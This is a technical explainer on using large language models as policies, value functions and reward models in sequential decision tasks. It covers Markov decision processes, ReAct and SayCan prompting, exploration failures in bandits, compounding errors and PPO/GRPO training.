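# Large language models as policy, value function and reward model in sequential decision-making

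## What a sequential decision is, and the three questions a language model can answer about it

A sequential decision problem is a task that takes several actions, each of which changes the situation in which the next one is taken. Examples include playing chess, buying a jacket on a website, fixing a bug and working through a long calculation. A large language model, a program that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, can have three roles in such a task. As a policy, it chooses the actions. As a value function, it estimates, partway through, how likely the task is to end well. As a reward model, it grades a finished attempt or a single step.

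The terms policy, value function and reward model come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The field uses a standard mathematical framework to describe its tasks, and the difference between the three roles is hard to explain without it.

### The Markov decision process

The Markov decision process (MDP) grew out of operations research in the 1950s. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces it with the example of a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The transition is how the room then warms or cools, a physical process that the thermostat can influence but not fully control. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two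 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing the action, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

"Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the process got there. Whoever defines the state has to include enough information to make this true. If the heater needs ten minutes to warm up, the state must include how long the heater has been on as well as the temperature.

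The state at time t is sₜ and the action is aₜ. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s, the transition P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that s′ comes next, and r(s, a) is the reward. A full run of the task is a trajectory, or attempt. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each action under the policy and the probability of each transition that follows.

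Three more quantities look ahead. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define them for language models as follows:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected sum of rewards from s onward if the policy π keeps choosing.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the same expectation when the next action is a and π takes over afterwards.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

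The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

The advantages in any state therefore average to zero when weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each action. An action with a positive advantage has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state, which may itself be low.

Many treatments also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward soon counts for more than the same reward later. Researchers working on language models mostly set γ to 1. Lambert argues that because the reward scores the whole response, there is no principled reason to weight some of its tokens less than others, though he expects that discounting may matter again for agents that take many real actions. With γ = 1, and a reward of 1 for success at the end and 0 everywhere else,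 V(s) is the probability of success from s. Most tasks in later chapters have this form.

### Writing text as a decision process

The definition also covers a language model generating text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Han and Hu's formulation, the state is the prompt plus every token so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The reward is zero until the model emits the token that ends the response, and then equals the score of the whole response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of possible actions at each point between 32,000 and 128,000, the size of a typical vocabulary. A language model is a policy as it stands, because it already computes a probability for each of these actions.

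The Markov condition holds here too if the state is large enough. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the full context window (the text the model can take in at once), not the last token alone, determines what comes next.

When a model uses a tool or acts in an outside environment, for example by clicking a link or typing a command, the reply may reveal only part of the environment's state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a text game in which an agent enters "go south" and reads that it is now in front of a garden, while the full map stays hidden. This kind of problem is called a partially observable MDP. The usual remedy is to treat the whole history of actions and observations as the state.

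That remedy can fail, as Zhang (2026) shows in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for credit assignment (working out which actions caused a success or failure). The survey constructs two worlds that produce identical logs of text, actions and rewards, although a given action helps on average in one and harms on average in the other. No method that uses only the logs can determine which world produced them. This problem hardly arises for a calculation on paper, where the text contains nearly all the relevant information, but it can arise for a website with a hidden stock level.

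*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes many kinds of tasks in this form. The table adapts some of its entries.

| Task | State | Action | What makes the next state | Reward | Can one go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household text game | Where the agent and objects are | A permitted command | The simulator | 1 if the goal holds | Sometimes |
| Web task | The pages and choices so far | A click, search or entry | The site, which may change by itself | 1 if the goal holds | Sometimes |
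| Mathematics | The problem and the reasoning so far | A line of reasoning | Appending the line | 1 if the final answer is right | Yes |
| Tool use | The problem and the calls so far | A tool call | Appending the call and its result | 1 if the task is complete | Sometimes |
| Code | The problem and the program so far | A token | Appending the token | For example, the share of tests passed | Yes |

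The last column matters because a good way to learn the value of a state is to return to it several times and see how things turn out. Anyone can return to a half-written proof by pasting it back into the model, but pasting text back in does not undo an order that has gone through on a live shopping site. Zhang warns that feeding the same text back to a model does not restore the environment that the text describes.

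### How much counts as one action

Unlike the thermostat, a language model has no obvious unit of action. The actions in the table include single tokens, lines of reasoning and whole commands.

At the finest level, each token is an action. At the next level, an action is a reasoning step. *TDRM* (2025), a method for training reward models, treats each new sentence as one action, while other work splits the text at blank lines. At the level above that, an action is a turn, meaning everything the model writes before the environment responds, such as some private reasoning followed by a tool call. Lambert describes a limiting case, common in training chat models, in which the entire response is one action with one score, so the sequence has length one and no transitions.

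These descriptions are compatible because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). They differ in how many decisions must share the credit for one final reward. Zhang gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for a grade-school maths answer and 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. In one setup for fixing real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Such an attempt contains about 64 decisions if each turn counts as one, but thousands if each token does, nearly all of them trivial.

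The choice of level also affects how well a value function can learn. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that token-level value estimates become noisier when a model interacts with an environment, because the state changes unevenly. Each action within a response adds one token, but between responses the environment adds a whole block of text at once. They found that turn-level actions worked better in a simulated web shop and a box-pushing puzzle. Their models were small, at 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so the results justify little more than taking turn-level actions seriously for tool use. A sensible default is to end each action where the environment responds. In pure reasoning, nothing responds before the end, so where one action stops and the next begins is largely a convention.

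### The three questions

**What should the agent do next?** A policy takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each action. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) call using a language model in this role direct policy modelling. The environment executes the model's output as a command, if necessary after a program has matched it to the nearest permitted one.

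**How likely is success from here?** A value function takes a state and returns a number that estimates future success from that state. It does not choose an action by itself, but anyone who can try several actions can compare the values of the states they lead to.

**How good was this attempt, or this step?** A reward model scores something the policy has already done. An outcome reward model scores a finished attempt, while a process reward model scores each step. Lambert summarizes outcome scoring as whether the answer ends up correct, and process scoring as whether the reasoning steps are sound. A program that runs tests can also score outcomes, as can a judge, which is an ordinary language model prompted for a score, so the grader need not be a specially trained model.

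*Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which proposes a general design for such systems, notes that authors often use "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably. Part of the confusion arises because, as Lambert describes them, an outcome reward model and a value function can share the same architecture, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per token. An outcome reward model can also output a prediction about the final answer halfway through a solution, which looks much like a value. The two differ in their training targets. The outcome model learns from fixed labels on a stored set of attempts, while the value function usually learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, so its targets change as the policy does.

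Other surveys divide the roles differently. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses agent, planner and reward. Its planner writes sub-goals, so it is a policy whose actions are large steps. Li uses policy, value function and transition model, where the transition model is a language model that predicts what the environment will do. This is a fourth role, but a simulator or the actual environment often fills it instead.

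### A worked example: the heated mug

Researchers have for years tested language models as agents in ALFWorld, a text version of a simulated household. *SAPO* (2026) reproduces a run in which a small model has to heat an apple and put it on a side table. The model first reasons that it must find an apple, then issues the command `go to diningtable 1`. Commands must follow fixed patterns, which *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) lists: take an object from somewhere, heat it with an appliance, put it in or on something.

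In a related task, the agent must put a heated mug on the table. It is holding a cold mug, and a microwave and the table are both within reach. Suppose the policy considers only two actions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | Policy's probability | Chance of success afterwards, Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug on the table now | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.21 |
| Heat the mug first | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.49 |

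The value of the state is V = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, and subtracting it from each Q gives the advantages. Placing the cold mug leaves some chance of success, because the agent may still notice the mistake, pick the mug up again and heat it. Heating first can still fail, since the agent may then put the mug in the wrong place.

The policy outputs an action, which is wrong seven times in ten. A perfect value function outputs 0.31 for the same state. An outcome reward model can score the attempt only after it ends, and should then give a score near 1 if the mug on the table is hot and near 0 if it is cold. A process reward model can score each move as soon as the agent makes it, giving a low score for placing the cold mug and a high score for heating it.

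The example also shows why adding a second role can help. An agent that always takes the policy's most probable action succeeds 10% of the time, and one that samples from the policy succeeds 31% of the time. If the agent uses an accurate value function to compare the two resulting states and moves to the better one, it succeeds 80% of the time, because it takes the action the policy ranked second. Tree search extends this comparison over many steps.

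Because the simulator is deterministic and gives no reward before the end, an action's advantage equals the change in value it causes. Heating the mug raises the value from 0.31 to 0.8, and if the attempt then succeeds, the remaining steps raise it to 1. The gains, 0.49 and 0.20, add up to 0.69, which is the final reward minus the starting value. Grading steps by change in value therefore divides the outcome among them, unlike grading them as right or wrong.

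### Value depends on who continues

Every Q in the mug table rests on the unstated assumption that this same policy will make all the later choices. If a more careful agent that always checks the mug before finishing made them instead, the chance of success after placing the mug cold might rise from 0.1 to 0.75, even though the move itself would be no better and the mug just as cold.

Mathematics gives a clearer example. The line "17 × 3 = 41" is wrong whoever reads it, but a strong solver may catch the mistake and finish correctly nine times in ten. The state after that line then has a value of 0.9 under the strong solver and perhaps 0.05 under a weak one. Conversely, a correct first line of a hard proof has almost no value under a model that cannot finish the proof. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the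 same distinction between a process reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, and a value model, which predicts whether a correct answer will follow.

The distinction matters because people often don't measure the two things separately. Human labels for steps are expensive, so people instead sample several rollouts, which are continuations from a given state to the end of the task, and calculate the fraction that succeed. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) presents this average as an unbiased estimate of the state's value under the policy that generated the continuations. It is, but it doesn't estimate whether the last step was correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that models trained on such labels were worse at locating mistakes than models trained on human labels, which they attribute to confusing a state's value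 with a step's correctness.

Scoring steps by correctness also has a limit, because some steps are neither correct nor incorrect. An agent that walks to the fridge before the microwave may have taken a detour, but it hasn't made an error. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 were designed for steps whose correctness nobody could check directly. On household and web tasks, a step score will often have to measure progress towards the goal, which makes it closer to a value. Anyone using such a score should know which policy it assumes will take the remaining steps.

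### More than one attempt

So far the agent has had one try. If someone resets the kitchen and the policy tries again, and if each attempt succeeds with probability p independently of the rest, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the mug, with p = 0.31, this gives 0.52 for two attempts, 0.77 for four and 0.95 for eight.

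The formula applies to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average into it gives answers that are too high. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 0.62 on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is again 0.31, but its pass@8 is about 0.50, because more tries don't help on the tasks it never solves.

A high pass@k also does not guarantee a correct final answer, because something still has to pick a correct attempt out of the k. In best-of-N, for example, a verifier scores N attempts and keeps the top one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks. On average, at least one solution was right for 74.7% of problems, while the most common answer among the eight was right for 66.2%. A better selector could therefore have added at most 8.5 percentage points.

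The same arithmetic shows that one popular way of labelling steps can mark a step as correct even when it is unlikely to lead to success. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two versions of the rollout label. The soft version records the fraction of continuations that succeed, and the hard version marks a step as correct if at least one succeeds. The probability of a positive hard label is therefore pass@k, with p set to the value of the state after the step. That value is 0.1 after placing the cold mug, so with eight continuations the move would be labelled correct 57% of the time.

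## Prompting a language model to choose actions

The simplest way to turn a language model into a policy is to describe the situation in a prompt and ask for the next action. A program runs that action, adds the result to the prompt and asks again. This needs no training, so it is usually the first thing to try, and it gives a baseline for more elaborate methods.

### The loop

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, use a prompt that shows all the parts. Their task is a multi-armed bandit, a standard test problem named after slot machines. Each of several options pays a random reward with an unknown average, and the agent has a fixed number of tries in which to collect as much as it can. In this version the options are coloured buttons, and each round goes as follows:

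1. The program writes the instructions: there are five buttons (red, green, blue, yellow and orange), and the aim is to maximise total reward.
2. It states the output format. The model should think briefly and finish with `ACTION=` and the name of a button.
3. It adds the history, one line per earlier try, with the button and the reward.
4. The model writes up to 256 tokens, reasoning included.
5. The program searches this text for the pattern and extracts the action. If it finds no valid action, it picks one at random.
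6. The program runs the action, adds the new reward to the history and starts the next round.

The resulting policy depends on more than the model. If z is the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, the probability of action a in state s is

π(a | s) = Σ_z P(z | s) · P(a | s, z)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write. Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the options or the length of the history can change the reasoning, and with it the policy. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, separate the agent from the harness. The agent is the model plus its prompt and its way of turning output into actions. The harness is the surrounding software, which runs tools, stores memory and retries after failures. They report that the harness, more often than the model, limits how long a task the system can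 finish.

The whole history can serve as the state until it no longer fits in the context window. The program that runs the model, called a harness, then has to drop or summarise part of it. Schmied and colleagues keep only the most recent steps. Chen and colleagues point out that a harness can handle a very long task with a short context by summarising aggressively, but that this risks losing a detail the agent needs later.

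Listing the permitted actions in the prompt also matters. Schmied and colleagues found that high performance at noughts and crosses depended on it.

### Reasoning between actions

Early prompts for agents generally asked for the action alone. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model write down its reasoning between actions. It enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. An action from L, called a thought, adds text to the context, where it can influence later choices, but does not change the environment or return an observation. In the household game ALFWorld, the model might use a thought to split the goal into parts, record that one part is finished, or propose looking for a lamp on a desk.

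Yao and colleagues used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without changing its weights. The model learned the format from one to six worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, they made acting-only prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same examples. On 134 unseen ALFWorld games, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time, and the best acting-only prompt 45%. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, ReAct succeeded 40% of the time, acting-only prompting 30%, and expert humans 60%.

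The result from the best of six prompts overstates how well ReAct typically performs. The average success rate across ReAct prompts on ALFWorld was 57%, though even the worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best acting-only prompt. A further control limited the thoughts to restating what the agent could see and what remained to be done. The best prompt in this control reached 53%, so planning and common sense in ReAct's thoughts seem to have contributed a good deal.

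Thoughts helped less with questions that required several Wikipedia lookups. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, acting alone 25.7%, and reasoning without lookups 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read samples of the failures. Invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned and for none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In one common error, the model repeated the same thoughts and actions in a loop. The researchers suspected that this happened because the model always took the most probable next token.

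*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. In its experiments, performance on tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the test task, and was not explained by interleaving thoughts with actions or by the specific content of the thoughts. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms reduced performance. The original set-up is open to this criticism because Yao and colleagues wrote separate examples for each of the six types of household task, so an agent asked to heat an object was first shown examples of heating one. Similarity cannot explain ReAct's whole advantage over acting alone, since both prompts used the same examples, but its effect suggests that the 71% success rate is too optimistic for an unfamiliar kind of task.

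The benefit also depended on the model's size. For models with 8 or 62 billion parameters, ReAct prompting was the worst of four methods on the Wikipedia questions. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, the same models did better with ReAct than with any of the other three methods. Small models evidently learned to combine reasoning and acting from fine-tuning but not from a few examples in a prompt.

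### Keeping to the actions that exist

A language model may suggest a sensible action that the agent cannot take. For example, when asked to help with a spill, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot does not have one.

One solution is to let the model write freely and then translate its text into valid actions. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tried this in VirtualHome, a household simulator with 42 basic actions. Large models wrote plausible plans, but most would not run. A plan might include "microwave the chocolate milk", which the simulator could not interpret, or "open TV" where the correct command was to switch it on.

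Their program uses a second language model to turn the suggested phrase and every permitted action into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar. It then picks the permitted action with the highest value of

similarity(phrase, action) + β · (mean log-probability of the phrase)

where β sets how much the planning model's own confidence counts. The program adds the chosen action to the prompt in place of the original phrase, so that the model plans its next step from what the agent will really do. If even the best score is low, the program stops.

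Translating each step into the nearest permitted action, together with a better choice of worked example, raised the executability of the plans from 18% to 79%. An executable plan uses only recognised commands and meets conditions such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Human raters, however, judged the translated plans somewhat less correct than the untranslated ones. The nearest permitted action can be the wrong one, and Huang and colleagues note that a plan can be highly executable without completing the task, for example if it only has the agent walk around the house.

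Translation is most useful when the list of actions is too long to include in the prompt. In *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and Zhu (2024) had a model choose tags for Amazon products from 13,330 possibilities. The model initially outperformed a conventional bandit algorithm, but only the algorithm improved over time. A system that relied on the model at first and gradually shifted to the algorithm earned an average reward of 0.336, compared with 0.054 for the baselines, and called the model in only 1.5% of rounds. The model's failure to improve is weak evidence about language models in general, because the models tested had at most 780 million parameters and the basic prompt included the current product but no feedback from earlier rounds.

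The other approach never lets the model write an action of its own. In SayCan, a robot system described by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, the robot has a fixed set of short skills, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model computes how probable each description is as the next line of a plan for the user's instruction. Separately, a value function trained by reinforcement learning estimates, from what the robot sees, the chance that it would complete the skill. The robot takes the skill with the highest product:

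p(skill advances the instruction) ∝ p(robot completes the skill | state) · p(description | instruction)

Suppose someone asks a robot for an apple (the numbers here are invented). The language model gives "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. No apple is in view, so the value function gives picking one up a 0.05 chance of success and finding one 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to look for an apple.

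The formula assumes that a failed skill never helps, and that the probability that a completed skill helps equals the probability the language model gives to its description. The second assumption is rough because the score of a longer description is a product of more token probabilities, so it tends to be lower however useful the skill is. The value function is narrower than the one in the mug example because it estimates only the chance of completing one skill, not whether that skill serves the user's goal.

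Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters approved 84% of its plans, compared with 67% when the value function was removed and 74% when the language model wrote free text that was then matched to the nearest skill. The difference was largest on the 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, where raters approved 64% of SayCan's plans, 18% without the value function and 36% with free text. The robot successfully carried out 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. The language model caused 65% of the errors, often by stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects. The prompt also listed the skills chosen but not their results, so the model had no direct information about whether a skill had failed.

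If there are only a few actions, listing them in the prompt and checking that the model's answer is on the list is normally enough. SayCan's method is more demanding because it scores every action and needs access to the model's token probabilities. It makes sense when the possible actions depend on the state of the physical world and something other than the language model can measure which are possible.

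### Too little exploration

An agent can follow the format and still choose badly. Schmied and colleagues studied why, using Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They ran each model on 64 bandits, each with ten buttons, for 50 steps. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried just 45%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after the first ten steps, because they had found one that gave a fairly high reward and kept pressing it. This behaviour is called greedy because the agent takes the best option it has seen, even though an untried one may be better.

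The smallest model had a more basic fault, which was to repeat the most frequent action in its history regardless of reward. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repetitions of one action, the smallest model chose that action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. They suspect that this tendency comes from training on text, where models learn to continue patterns.

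They then asked the 27-billion-parameter model to apply upper confidence bound (UCB), an algorithm that solves the problem well. UCB scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has pressed it, then picks the button with the highest score. The model had 2,048 tokens per step for the calculation. It identified the right button in 87% of cases but often pressed a different one. After correct reasoning, 64% of its actions were greedy according to the paper's introduction, while the detailed results give 58% greedy and 21% optimal.

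Under the paper's definitions, this gap looks much like the first failure. Schmied and colleagues call an action optimal if its button has the highest UCB score of all, and greedy if its button has the highest score among those already tried. The two can differ only while some button is untried. So in the greedy cases, the model had calculated that it should press an untried button but pressed one it had already tried.

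When the surrounding program made the agent try every button once at the start, most of this problem disappeared, and the largest model performed nearly as well as UCB. The model could use information about the buttons but did not collect it on its own. Reinforcement learning also increased exploration, as the next section explains. All of these results come from small and medium-sized models released in 2024, and 50 tries were too few to test twenty buttons properly.

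*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested the larger commercial models DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Each model chose between two planets, X and Y, in 200 runs of 100 trials per condition. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models at their least random setting chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They nearly always started with X and tended to keep choosing it after an early win. People on the same kind of task split their choices about evenly.

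When the two planets were equally rewarding, every strategy earned 25 rewards on average, so sticking with one planet did not lower the total. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models typically earned about 73 or 74 rewards, and a perfect player would average 75. But X was also the planet the models habitually tried first, so this condition did not test what happens when they try the worse planet first. Making the output more random did not produce useful exploration, and at the most random setting Gemini-2.5's total fell from 74 to 50.

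The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues allowed only one token per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Written reasoning more than doubled exploration in the larger Gemma models, so this study describes how these models choose when they must answer immediately.

### How errors compound

Bandits have no real sequence, because one press does not change what the next press can do. On longer tasks a second difficulty appears, which is simple arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the number of steps it can manage:

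t = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |

People have drawn both pessimistic and optimistic conclusions from the formula. An agent that is right 99% of the time has only an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. But raising its accuracy to 99.9%, which looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the optimistic conclusion.

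Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Many mistakes are not fatal. The agent in the mug example can pick the cold mug up again and heat it. If an agent repairs half its mistakes before they do any damage, an accuracy of 0.99 is effectively 0.995, and the 50% point moves from 69 steps to 138. Steps may also not be independent, a possibility Sinha and colleagues investigated.

One experiment tested models on a task that required no planning and no knowledge from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But when Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this experiment, answered without reasoning, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%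 within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The model's accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer or because the model's earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse than at the start even with an error-free history, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with another error.

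Increasing model size solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still dropped when the history contained mistakes. Neither asking models to check their own answers nor prompting them to reason step by step fully solved this second problem.

Thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training may reward getting the task right over continuing the text plausibly, or the model may benefit from working out each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Consistent with the second reason, removing earlier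 turns from the prompt also helped models that did not think. Removing turns is riskier in a game or on a website, where they may hold the only record of what the agent has seen.

Thinking also increased how much a model could do at once. Large models without reasoning could not reliably add up more than about six words given together. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work, but they also found self-conditioning in ALFWorld and WebShop.

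### What current models can do

The best recent test of prompted exploration is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small video games without instructions, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has at most five keys, an undo command and the ability to select a cell, and it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers checked, with runs of up to a million steps, that random players could not get past the levels after the first.

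*ARC-AGI-3* scores an agent by comparing the number of moves it needs with the number people need, so blind trial and error lowers the score but reasoning between moves does not. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness by September, at a cost of $26,000. It is therefore no longer fair to describe language models in general as unable to explore, although a game with hidden rules and a bandit with noisy rewards test somewhat different things.

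The harness made a large difference to these scores. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it ran with OpenAI's own harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but again only with an adapted set-up.

Besides pasting in the history, even the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's description of these notes, which used a compact code to record the current level, the position of the moving parts and what each control did. In effect, the model writes its own summary of the state, and its next action depends on how good that summary is.

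Most of the failures in this section occur under narrower conditions than their names suggest. Copying the most frequent action was mainly a problem in a 2-billion-parameter model. The evidence for the gap between knowing and doing comes from a 27-billion-parameter model that is now two generations old. Self-conditioning is harder to attribute to small model size because it affected some of the largest open models of 2025, though only when they answered without trained reasoning. People still run models that way to save time and money, and they can expect these failures.

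## Training the policy by reinforcement learning

Prompting changes only a model's input, whereas reinforcement learning updates its weights, using the model's own scored attempts as training data. Unlike a model trained to copy recorded solutions, a model trained this way can, at least in principle, find better ones than those already known.

### From attempts to updates

One round of training goes as follows:

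1. The current policy makes several attempts at each task in a batch.
2. A verifier scores each attempt, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program turns the scores into an estimated advantage for each action.
4. It adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely in the states where the policy took them, and actions with a negative advantage become less likely.
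5. The updated policy makes new attempts, and the next round begins.

Step 4 follows a rule called the policy gradient, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give in essentially this form:

∇J(θ) = E[ Â · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected reward and Â for the estimated advantage. The term ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that makes action a more likely. The weights move in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative, and the size of the advantage sets how far they move.

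Attempts take a long time to generate, so programs often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the attempts, and a large change based on old data can ruin it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) guards against this. It tracks the ratio ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s), which compares an action's probability now with its probability when the policy took it, and maximises

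J_PPO(θ) = E[ min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ) ]

The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy took an action with probability 0.30. The objective stops rising once the new policy's probability for that action passes 0.36 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.24 if it is negative. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient that corrects the probability when an update has moved it the wrong way.

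PPO usually gets its advantages from a critic, a value function trained alongside the policy. Yang and colleagues note that the critic is often about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

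GRPO uses this advantage in the same clipped objective and subtracts a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before training.

### One score for every action

Suppose a policy attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every action in a successful attempt receives +1.73, regardless of how much it contributed to the success.

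In one of the two successful attempts at the heated-mug task, the agent might put the mug down cold, notice the mistake and go back to heat it. GRPO reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. If the agent heats the mug properly in a failed attempt but then leaves it in the wrong place, GRPO makes heating less likely.

Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel out. In the earlier mug example, the policy succeeded 80% of the time after heating first and 10% of the time after putting the mug down cold. With a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.46, heating first would receive an average score of +1.06 and putting the mug down −0.45, so both scores would have the right sign. Individual scores are noisy, however, because each also reflects everything else that happened in the attempt. Isolating the effect of one action therefore takes more attempts when each attempt contains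 more actions.

Agents' attempts often run for 10 to 100 turns or more. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Classical theory suggests that training without a critic should fail on long sequences, and in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) ask why it works as well as it does. They argue that when the training program computes the update, the model's attention mechanism carries information about later success back to earlier positions. Their derivation applies to a smoothed version of text generation, which approximates real generation well only when the model is nearly certain of each token.

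GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If a policy succeeds at a task 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Returning to each state to try several actions would assign credit more precisely, but it multiplies the number of attempts, and many environments don't allow it. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison without extra attempts. Its method, GiGPO, relies on attempts at the same task often passing through the same state, such as the same page of search results.

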